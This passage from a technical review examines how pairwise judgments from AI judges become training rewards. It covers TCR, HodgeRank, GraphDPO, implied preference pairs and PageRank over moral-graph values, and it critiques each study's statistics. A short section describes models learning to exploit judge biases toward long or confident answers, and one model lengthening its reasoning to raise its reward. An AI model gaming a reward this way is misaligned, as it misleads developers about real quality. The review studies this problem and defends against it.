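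Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the probability reward to the judge's reasoning, which usually determines the verdict before the judge states it. The probability of the verdict is then close to 0 or 1. In a related model that rated single responses, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9. Such a reward shows little more than whether a response beat the reference, while a count of wins over seven opponents can take eight values.

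Extra computation does not explain the gain. With a smaller judge, the researchers gave the probability method as many judge calls as the ranking method. The probability method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval2 with a majority vote and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while the ranking method, using wins within the group, scored 36.4. But the extra calls seem to have repeated the comparison with the same reference, so the improvement may come as much from having more opponents as from using a ranking.

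The evidence for removing cycles is weaker. The main results include cycle removal only in combination with voting, and the two together raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 38.7 to 40.0. In a separate test, leaving out cycle removal lowered the score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, also fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively.

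All four differences favour cycle removal, but they are small. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the separate test used eight votes, then voting without cycle removal scored 38.1, which is lower than the score with a single vote per pair.

### Training with TCR

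Liu and colleagues compared more rules and repeated each training run five times. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 real user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives win rates and their standard deviations over the five runs on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Judge scores each response from 1 to 10 | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
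| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| Cycles broken by reversing random judgments | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Cycles broken by deleting random judgments | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR scored 1.3 points higher than win rate. With five runs each, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so this result alone could be due to chance. But TCR also led by 0.8 to 1.7 points in further runs with four sets of instructions for the judge, and by 0.6 points when the researchers trained a smaller model with a variant of GRPO. So its lead over this win-rate baseline is probably real.

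TCR's lead over win rate is more stable than the scores. One of the four sets of instructions was also used in the main runs, but this time win rate scored 50.6 instead of 51.6, and TCR scored 51.8 instead of 52.9. Repeating the experiment changed each score by about as much as the gap between the two methods.

It is also doubtful that removing cycles produced the lead. TCR and HodgeRank give different advantages only in groups with cycles, so comparing them is the fairest test of cycle removal. TCR scored 0.4 points higher than HodgeRank, a gap that chance could easily produce.

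HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher than win rate, although the two should give almost the same advantages. If win rate counts a tie as half a win, the advantages are identical and the gap must be due to chance. If it counts a tie as no win, the advantages differ slightly in groups with ties. For example, when four responses are ranked consistently and the middle two tie, HodgeRank gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, while this version of win rate gives +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. About 8% of pairs tied in the tests of AI judges, so 39% of groups of four would contain at least one tie if ties were independent.

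Ties do not fully explain the differences in scores either. The two methods that break cycles at random also give the same rewards as TCR in every group without a cycle, but they scored only 51.6 and 51.0. So the scores of four methods with identical rewards in most groups differed by up to 1.9 points. With these instructions, the judge produced cycles in only 6.7% of groups of four, which seems too few to cause such a spread. Liu and colleagues used groups of up to eight, and cycles would be more common in the larger groups. Unless those extra cycles account for the spread, much of it must be chance.

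On MT-Bench, which tests conversations, TCR scored 8.06 on the first turn, while win rate scored 7.58. The standard deviations were about 0.1, so the gap was far larger than chance would explain. But Elo scored 7.87 without removing any cycles, and direct scoring reached 7.93, so something other than cycles must have lowered the win-rate scores. HodgeRank's result doesn't help identify the cause, because the researchers tested it only on Arena-Hard.

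The Rank Centrality runs may have used reversed rewards, because the pseudocode moves the walker from winners to losers. In a consistently ranked group of four, this would give the worst response an advantage of +1.65 and the best −0.93. Training on such rewards should make a model worse, and the writing score did fall, from 55.3 before training to 49.8. But the maths score rose from 45.0 to 50.0, the best of any method, and the overall score rose slightly. The results therefore do not show whether the program had the same error as the pseudocode.

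The Plackett–Luce pseudocode also has a flaw. It gives a response with no wins a strength of zero, then uses the logarithm of the strength as the reward, which would be minus infinity. Every group without cycles contains such a response, so the actual program must have handled this case differently, and the reward for the worst response would depend heavily on how.

The experiment supports comparing responses more strongly than it supports any particular rule for turning those comparisons into rankings. On Arena-Hard, win rate beat direct scoring by 3.2 points, while all the pairwise methods except Rank Centrality were within 1.9 points of each other. Win rate also did better than direct scoring on WritingBench, but direct scoring was ahead on MT-Bench.

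### Learning to please the judge

If a judge consistently favours long or confident answers, training rewards those traits in group after group, and the model's answers may become longer or more confident without becoming better.

Rewarding a judge for consistency could strengthen a bias. In *SERL* (2025), one model both writes the responses and compares them. Each response's reward is its win rate within the group, and each judgment earns a reward if the response it chose ranks above the one it rejected in the overall order. A judge that always preferred the longer response would earn the full reward for every judgment. SERL addresses length bias separately, by using only comparisons between responses of similar length and giving more credit to shorter winners.

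Tests with a different judge help avoid mistaking such effects for progress. Liu and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with GPT-4.1 and Claude, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 for their final evaluation. A model that had learned only its training judge's quirks would probably do poorly in these tests, but one that had learned to exploit a preference common to many AI judges could still do well. AlpacaEval2 at least corrects its win rates for length.

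### Pairwise rewards in released models

Liu and colleagues name Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as leading models whose training uses pairwise comparison.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, acts as its own judge on tasks such as creative writing. It compares its responses using written criteria, some general and some specific to the task. During training, the developers keep updating the judge on problems with checkable answers, so that its judgments improve along with its writing. They acknowledge that the criteria discourage disclaimers and hedging, and so may favour confident answers even when the right answer is uncertain.

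*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a design for Nemotron 3 that needs fewer comparisons. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares them in a ring, each with the next and the last with the first. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in the first position and once in the second, which reduces the effect of position bias.

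In each comparison, the judge gives both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score sᵣ from 1, if the first response is far better, to 6, if the second is. A response's reward is its average helpfulness over its two comparisons. The ranking score counts only when the two helpfulness scores are equal, in which case the program adjusts them to

$$s_1 + (3.5 - s_r) \quad\text{and}\quad s_2 - (3.5 - s_r)$$

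If both responses get a 3 and the ranking score is 3, a slight preference for the first, the scores become 3.5 and 2.5.

The comparison therefore mainly improves the scores, and the program does not build a ranking from wins and losses. A ring is a poor basis for a ranking, but it is good enough here because helpfulness scores can be compared without a chain of judgments. However, a strict judge or a strong neighbour could lower a response's scores in ways that a fitted ranking might correct. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines the scores in the same way but has the judge compare every pair of responses to get a better signal.

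With this reward alone, the Nemotron 3 model's responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer. The judge was never given this reasoning, so a bias toward longer answers does not fully explain the growth. *Nemotron 3 Nano* suggests that the model was using more computation to get higher rewards, although most of these prompts needed little reasoning.

The developers therefore added a length term to the reward, again relative to the group. For the reasoning, with length ℓᵢ, each response first gets the weight

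$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

which is 1 for the shortest reasoning in the group and 0 for the longest. The program subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. It does the same for the length of the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get a further 0.5 if their original rewards are in roughly the top fifth of the group.

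Together, these terms can be worth up to two points on a five-point scale, so length can outweigh a clear difference in helpfulness. Restricting the bonuses to highly rated responses keeps them from going to answers that are merely short, though the first term has no such restriction. During training, the responses became 30% less verbose without losing accuracy.

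## Rankings as data for fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs fresh judgments throughout training, because the model keeps writing new responses. Developers can instead rank a set of responses once and turn the ranking into training examples. The usual ways of doing this keep very different amounts of the ranking. For eight responses to one prompt:

| Use of the ranking | Training data | Kept | Thrown away |
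|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the top response | 1 response | Which response came first | The other seven responses |
| DPO on the best and worst | 1 pair | The two ends | The six responses in between |
| DPO on every pair | 28 pairs | The whole order | Which pairs a judge actually compared |
| A loss over the list | 1 ordered list | The whole order | Ties, and which pairs a judge compared |

### Imitating the top response

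To test PGED, their method of merging several judges' preference graphs and removing the cycles, Hu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-14B write eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Three small judges (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) compared the responses, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to imitate PGED's top choices. For comparison, they tuned other copies on random responses, the longest responses, and the choices of ContraSolver, which looks for contradictions in the judgments of one model, here the much larger Qwen2-72B. The table gives each tuned model's win rate, with the untuned model at 50%.

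| Selection | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.1 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 44.6 | 52.7 |
| Longest | 50.0 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 50.6 | 56.0 |
| ContraSolver, one large judge | 51.1 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 50.8 | 56.1 |
| PGED, three small judges | 53.5 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

PGED gained about two points over the single large judge. But picking the longest response, which requires no judge, did as well as ContraSolver, so length may explain much of ContraSolver's gain over random selection. The experiment also doesn't show how much the merging contributed, because Hu and colleagues did not tune a model on the choices of any small judge alone.

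An earlier version of the work, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), scored the tuned models with a reward model and included Mistral-7B. PGED's lead over ContraSolver was 0.5 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.65 for Mistral-7B. The paper's Mistral averages, 62.85 for ContraSolver and 63.50 for PGED, are both half a point too high. The four scores for each method average 62.35 and 63.00, which puts ContraSolver about level with the untuned model, at 62.37.

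### Best-and-worst pairs

DPO needs a rejected response as well as a preferred one, and the obvious choice is the lowest-ranked response. This works when there are few responses per prompt, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that it stops working as the number grows. They sampled up to 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained four models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The models did not improve steadily with more samples, and some got worse.

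They then picked seven points in the distribution of scores (the maximum, the minimum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ either side of it) and trained on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best pairing was usually μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, about three percentage points more than pairing the maximum with the minimum. The win rate fell much further when the rejected response scored too high, to 34.63% for μ + 2σ against μ + σ.

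If the scores follow a normal distribution, μ − 2σ is about the fifth-worst of 200 responses, so a developer who has only a ranking could pick that one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the extreme pairs lead to overfitting, since those pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. Their practical recipe pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2σ below the mean. The exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extreme. In a group of eight, the worst response averages only 1.4σ below the mean, so the problem hardly arises.

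The preferred response in a pair seems to matter more than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred response largely limits what DPO can achieve, and cites experiments in which a randomly chosen rejected response worked about as well as the worst one. But a ranking doesn't show whether the preferred response is good. *AIR* (2025) compared high-scoring and low-scoring pairs with similar score gaps, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Training on the high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better overall. A developer who converts scores into ranks can no longer tell which pairs are poor and should be dropped.

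### Why separate pairs can conflict

Training on more pairs from a ranking uses more of its information. *MPPO* (2024) tested several ways of pairing responses and got the best results by comparing the top response with all the others. It is also possible to train on every pair, but then it matters whether the pairs are consistent with a single ranking.

DPO gives each response y to a prompt x the score

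$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much likelier the response has become than under the starting model, π_ref. The constant β sets the scale. For each pair, DPO minimises −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training starts with every score at zero, so each pair pushes its winner up by ½ and its loser down by ½.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each response wins once and loses once. If one training step contains all three pairs, their updates cancel and the model learns nothing. If the model trains on the pairs one at a time, the result depends on their order. With a step size of 1 and scores that move independently, training in the order given leaves A at −0.25, B at 0.12 and C at 0.13, with C highest only because its win came last.

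Suppose an aggregation rule produces the order A, B, C. This changes the pair C over A to A over C, so the pushes no longer cancel.

| Training data | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three judgments in the cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A over B and B over C | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| All three pairs from the order A, B, C | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss over the list A, B, C | +2/3 | +1/6 | −5/6 |

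B still gets one push up and one push down, but a score between those of A and C satisfies both pairs. In a cycle, no set of scores satisfies every pair. A common order removes this conflict even if the order is wrong.

### Losses over the whole list

The last row of the table comes from Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), an early method that trains on a ranked list directly. For the order 1 to n, its loss under the Plackett–Luce model is

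$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{k \ge i} e^{s_k}}$$

A later method, LiPO, instead weights the pairs using techniques from search ranking. Both methods need a strict order, and *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a poor fit when many responses are equally good.

Ties are a problem for ordinary DPO too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to the training data made translation and summarisation worse, because DPO has to treat one of the two responses as the winner. Variants that explicitly model the probability of a tie could train on the same pairs without this drop in performance.

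Listing tied answers in an arbitrary order can even reward a wrong answer. Suppose A solves a maths problem and B and C both fail. A program that lists them as A, B, C gives B a push of +1/6, as in the table.

### GraphDPO

Liu, Sun and colleagues at Amazon propose Graph Direct Preference Optimization (GraphDPO) to avoid this. The model writes K responses, usually eight, and a program scores each one. Responses with equal scores form a layer, and each response has an arrow to every response in a lower-scoring layer. The graph cannot contain a cycle because every arrow leads from a higher score to a lower one.

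Each response i with at least one response below it then has the loss

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ below } i} e^{s_j}}$$

and the method averages these losses. This is the Plackett–Luce probability of choosing i from a set that contains only i and the responses it beats. With two responses, one better than the other, the loss is the same as DPO's. In the example with one right answer, A gets +2/3 and B and C get −1/3 each. If all the responses are equal, there are no arrows and the prompt has no effect.

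In one of the paper's examples, two programs pass all the tests for a programming problem, three pass 60% and three pass none. The graph has 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 21 arrows. At the start of training, before averaging, the pushes are +0.86 for each program in the top layer, +0.46 in the middle and −1.04 at the bottom. These pushes would be the same if the middle programs passed only 10% of the tests, because GraphDPO uses the order and not the scores. But GRPO's advantage for the middle programs would fall from +0.31 to −0.45.

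All the responses in a layer beat the same set, so a program can add up each layer once and reuse the sums. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to K, whereas for a general graph it grows with the number of arrows. This saving hardly matters in practice, and the researchers' code used the slower calculation because it takes negligible computation compared with running the language model.

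The experiments used two versions of Qwen3-4B and sampled new responses from the current model throughout training, so they are closer to reinforcement learning than to training on a fixed dataset. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and APPS tests programming.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 84.2 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
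| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO on the best and worst of eight | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO came first on all three tests, and it beat LiPO by 2 to 4 points even without reference solutions. The last row adds a known correct solution to the top of each graph. SWEPO, which contrasts weighted groups of responses, came closest on GSM8K with 91.3 but did worse than LiPO on the other two tests. The very low starting score on MATH-500 probably reflects a limit of 2,000 tokens per response, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. Some of every method's improvement there may have come from teaching the model to finish within the limit.

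GraphDPO's gains over PRO seem to come from leaving tied responses unranked, and have little to do with transitivity. For a strict order, the two losses are the same apart from a constant factor, so they can differ only when responses tie. Answers to the maths problems are either right or wrong, so any group of eight contains ties and the graph has at most two layers. In a further test on GSM8K with two responses per prompt, the methods differed only in that PRO also trained on arbitrary orders of two right or two wrong answers. PRO scored 86.7 and GraphDPO 88.8. With eight responses the gap was 3.7 points. These results come from single training runs.

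Only APPS could show a benefit from deeper graphs. The trained model beat the untrained one by 16.8 points on prompts labelled as having two layers, 25.9 on those with three, and 36.2 on those with four or more. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to the graph structure, but the last group has just 13 prompts. The two-layer group has 329 of the 400 prompts, although only 47% of prompts had two or more layers, so it apparently includes prompts on which all eight programs scored the same. Where all eight already passed, there was nothing to improve. The comparison is also only with the untrained model, so another training method might show the same pattern.

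The scores in these experiments came from answer checks and unit tests. A judge's pairwise verdicts can contain cycles, which a developer would have to remove before building the graph. The researchers did not test GraphDPO on noisy preferences.

### Implied pairs are not new evidence

Converting a ranking into pairs can produce pairs that no judge compared. For example, if a judge compared only A with B and B with C, and preferred A to B and B to C, the ranking also produces the pair A over C. A training program usually treats this implied pair the same way as pairs that a judge compared.

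Suppose every judgment is right 80% of the time and all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely beforehand. If one judgment prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, the chance that A is better than C is 73%. If a judge then compares A with C directly and prefers A, the chance rises to 91%. Adding the implied pair, A over C, to the data treats it as if this third judgment had been made, even though the chance is still 73%.

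The number of such pairs grows quickly. If a judge compares eight responses in a chain, each beating the next, the seven judgments yield 28 pairs. The judgment between the k-th response and the next supports k(8 − k) of these pairs, so the middle judgment supports 16. If that judgment is wrong, all 16 pairs lose their support, though some may still be correct by chance. The same happens when a sorting program infers preferences to reduce calls to the judge.

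Errors that come from a single mistaken judgment are probably worse for training than independent ones. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reversed training pairs at random and found that DPO's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses fell from 63.6% with no reversals to 55.2% with 40% reversed. The model still learned something because most pairs about any kind of response were labeled correctly. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also simulates noise by swapping each pair independently. Pairs derived from one mistaken judgment all err in the same direction, so their errors can't average out within the prompt. They also agree with one another, so a check for cycles won't detect them.

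Even correct implied pairs can have unexpected effects, depending on the loss. In the table of pushes above, adding A over C doubles DPO's initial push on both responses. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, instead uses a fixed target of 1/τ for the gap between the scores in each pair. This is HodgeRank's least-squares problem with a different scale. With only A over B and B over C, both gaps can reach the target, so A ends up 2/τ above C. But the target for the implied pair is also 1/τ, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that adding it shrinks the distance between A and C to 4/(3τ), when more evidence that A is better should not bring their scores closer together. For a chain of eight, adding all the implied pairs reduces the distance from top to bottom from 7/τ to 1.75/τ.

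A sensible precaution is to record which pairs a judge compared and give the implied pairs less weight. It also helps to give every prompt the same total weight. Otherwise, a prompt with eight responses counts 28 times as much as one with two. GraphDPO averages its loss within each prompt. Its formula could also include a weight for each arrow, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Training the judge to be consistent

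Implied pairs can also be used to retrain the judge. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) started with 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of them to simulate noise. They ranked the summaries of each text by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and wrote out the pairs that the ranking implied. This gave 30,900 pairs without any new judgments. They trained Llama-3-8B on each set and tested the resulting judges on 200 texts.

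| Judge | Agreement with people | Groups of five without a cycle | Same verdict after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% |
| Trained on the noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| Trained on pairs from the rankings | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% |

The rankings made the judge more consistent but no more accurate, even though the data had doubled and ranking should have corrected some of the reversed labels. When the researchers randomly cut the second set to the size of the first, agreement with people was 69.1% with the rankings and 71.3% without them. They attribute the drop to information lost in the cut, but it is equally plausible that each implied pair carries less information than a judged one. The choice between Elo and Bradley–Terry for ranking the summaries made little difference to agreement.

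Consistency still helped with sorting, which relies on transitivity. On a search dataset, the judge trained on rankings agreed with the reference labels about as often as the other judge (75.0% against 74.7%), but when each sorted the documents, its order was closer to the reference order (a rank correlation of 0.610 against 0.581).

Liu, Guo and colleagues also found that a judge can become more accurate but less consistent. When DeepSeek's chat model reasoned before comparing summaries, its agreement with people rose from 72.7% to 74.9%, but the share of five-summary groups with no cycle in its preferences fell from 93.1% to 79.4%.

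Later work has had more success in raising accuracy. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. The judge first learned to apply written criteria, then to ignore features such as length and position, and finally to give the same verdict whether it scored two answers separately or compared them. Agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, and leaving out the final stage lowered it to 74.5%. That stage also adds training examples, so consistency may not explain the whole difference. The paper did not measure cycles.

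Forcing a judge to be transitive may also remove real information. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* extends an ordinary reward model with a part that can represent cycles. This model scored 74.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.5% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. The gain is small, but it suggests that some preferences do not fit a single score.

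## Ranking human values by transitive votes

Developers can also use a preference graph to rank values and decide which ones to train a model to express. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose such a graph, which they call a moral graph. Its nodes are values, and an arrow between two values means that participants judged one wiser than the other in a given context. They build the graph through Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about their values and the same people then vote on which values are wiser.

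The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023) set out the full plan, which also includes training a model on the result. OpenAI paid for the first trial.

### From an interview to a values card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that a person uses in making a choice and cares about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might want a place that is open that evening and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy is a value here, because being open just makes the dinner possible.

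Each participant picks one of three contentious prompts that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework asks how to make the child behave. In the third, a user asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects or about a time when the participant lived by it. It keeps asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing. It uses the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of these points, and the participant can ask for changes. In the study, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

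A card's list matters more than its title. Two people who both say they value honesty get different cards if one attends to how strong the evidence is and the other to how a listener might misread the words.

An interview can also lead a participant away from what they meant. In response to the first prompt, one participant said that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging other faiths would violate their own. The chatbot replied that the card would only guide ChatGPT's conversations with this participant. The participant then accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". But the researchers collect cards to guide a model's answers to everyone, so the participant accepted the card based on a false description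 of its use. The Meaning Alignment Institute had listed this danger beforehand, calling it "leading the witness".

A program then merges duplicates. It finds existing cards with similar points of attention and uses a language model to check whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card instead of a new one and says how well it fits. Afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. Merging also improves the ranking by keeping the votes for one value from being split between two versions of it.

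### Voting on stories

Participants vote on short stories written by GPT-4. The model picks pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and writes about someone who moves from one to the other. It first names something that both values are about, then explains what the change clarified. In one story, the narrator believes in discipline and feels exhausted by it. A conversation about astronomy then leads to hours of happy reading, and the narrator concludes that curiosity is the better route to achievement. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.

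One value is "wiser" than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Moving from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment does not qualify because it replaces one good with another, and participants did not rank these two values.

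If a majority says that the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier report on the same trial, describes stricter tests that discard an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too spread out. Every arrow belongs to a context, a phrase such as "When advising someone in distress" that a language model derives from the prompt.

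Arrows in a moral graph point from the less wise value to the wiser one, the opposite direction from those in the preference graphs used so far. A standard PageRank program can therefore use them without reversing them, and it picks the winning value for each context.

### Why PageRank and not direct votes

Klingefjord and colleagues use transitive votes to avoid simply selecting the most popular value. They argue that averaging values or counting votes would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". With transitive votes, if one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the first vote also counts towards D. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the referrals, instead of asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

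The 2023 proposal gives the argument in terms of people. Alice thinks that Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has thereby endorsed Betty's judgment in this area, so one might count her vote for Carla's value too. But Alice never considered Carla's value, and the Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. It therefore suggests an adjustable limit on how far up such a chain to go. (PageRank's damping has a similar effect.)

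This argument requires Alice to trust Betty's judgment of other values, not just to like the value Betty holds. The votes that place Carla's value above Betty's may also come from people who do not hold Betty's value, because participants in the trial judged stories chosen for their similarity to their own value, and a story did not have to include that value. Alice has given no sign of trusting these voters. In a chain of referrals, by contrast, each new name comes from the person just named.

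Chains of majorities are risky even if every participant is consistent, because majorities can form cycles. How risky depends on the size of the majorities. If a share q of the participants accepts each of the k arrows in a chain, the share that accepts all of them is at least

$$1 - k(1-q)$$

With q at 90%, at least 80% of people accept both arrows in a chain of two, so they should also place the last value above the first. With q at 60%, the formula guarantees only that 20% accept both, so a direct vote between the first and last values could go either way. The stricter tests for an arrow therefore make transitive votes much easier to justify, but even at 90%, a chain of five arrows does not guarantee a majority.

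PageRank can also give the highest score to a value that participants judged less wise than its rivals, because each value splits its score among the values judged wiser than it. If A and B each have an arrow to C, and C has one arrow to D and one to E, C scores highest, although participants judged both D and E wiser. One could avoid this by choosing only among values with no arrow to a wiser one.

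### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and one small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored.

They take the near-absence of cycles as a sign that the graph is coherent, but a graph this sparse has few chances to contain a cycle. Connecting 85 values takes at least 84 arrows, and a connected graph with only 84 cannot contain a cycle, whichever way the arrows point. One small cycle is roughly what chance would produce. If 100 arrows joined random pairs of the 85 values and pointed in random directions, the expected number of three-value cycles would be about 0.5. It would be about 1.5 if the values split evenly among the three prompts and no arrow crossed from one prompt to another.

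The votes on single arrows are better evidence of agreement. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. (The later paper's count of 100 arrows may reflect a different threshold.) The institute also found cases where a Republican and a Democrat gave different values, then both judged the same third value wiser than their own.

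The main evidence for PageRank over direct votes concerns a value called "Informed Autonomy". Klingefjord and colleagues searched the interviews on the abortion prompt for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and treated this experience as expertise. They found 60 such interviews, with 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, at 22%, or about 13 interviews. As more participants voted, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The researchers see this as expertise surfacing without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are.

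The abstract says that expert values "often" rise like this, but the paper gives detailed evidence for only this case. The rise is also less surprising than it looks, because all values start with the same PageRank score, so any value that finishes at the top must have risen. The other 47 or so people with the same experience expressed different values, so it isn't clear why this one should count as the expert view. A stronger test would follow all 20 values and compare their final ranks with those of values from people without the experience.

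### What the 89% measures

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank assumes transitivity. They say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step, and that more research is needed beyond that. As evidence, they report that 89% of participants agreed their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Participants were asked this after the votes, when they saw their value between two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise.

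This result does not test transitivity, even for one step. A participant who agrees that their value (B) is fairly placed between a less wise neighbour (A) and a wiser one (C) supports the arrows from A to B and from B to C. Transitivity concerns the comparison between A and C, which the question left out. Researchers could easily test it directly by showing new participants only A and C, with a story about moving from one to the other, and checking whether they agree with the order that the chain implies.

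The answers do show that people usually accept what others decided about values close to their own, which is useful for a process that needs public support. But a participant may think a value's loss was fair and still consider that value the wiser one. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same 89% as participants who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, since the winner may be several arrows away from the neighbour that a participant saw.

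In the survey, 89.1% of participants also said they felt well represented, and about 75% said they gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute cautions that these people judged only the process and had never used a model trained on its result. It expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### The influence of the stories

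With 100 arrows for 85 values, the choice of stories can easily decide which value wins. Even if the values split evenly among the three prompts, about 1,160 pairs of values shared a prompt, and the arrows cover fewer than one in ten of them. A value that never appears as the wiser one in a story keeps the lowest possible score, however wise participants would have found it. A value can also win with a single arrow if that arrow comes from a high-scoring value.

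The method uses GPT-4 at nearly every stage, to conduct the interviews, pick the pairs of values and write the argument for each move. The researchers tell it to present each move as a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who answers yes may be agreeing with the argument or just responding to a well-told story.

Klingefjord and colleagues list this bias as a limitation and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. They also defend the stories as a form of deliberation, because voters see a reason for the move before they judge it. They might later replace the generated stories with real changes of mind from users' conversations.

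One check would be to write a story in the opposite direction for every pair. A story about a person who follows every passing interest and finishes nothing, then learns the worth of discipline, might be as persuasive as the one about astronomy. If most participants approved of both moves, the votes would reflect the writing more than the values. A reader raised a similar point in a comment on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* (2024), the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong, by asking whether the researchers had data on how the results change when the process does.

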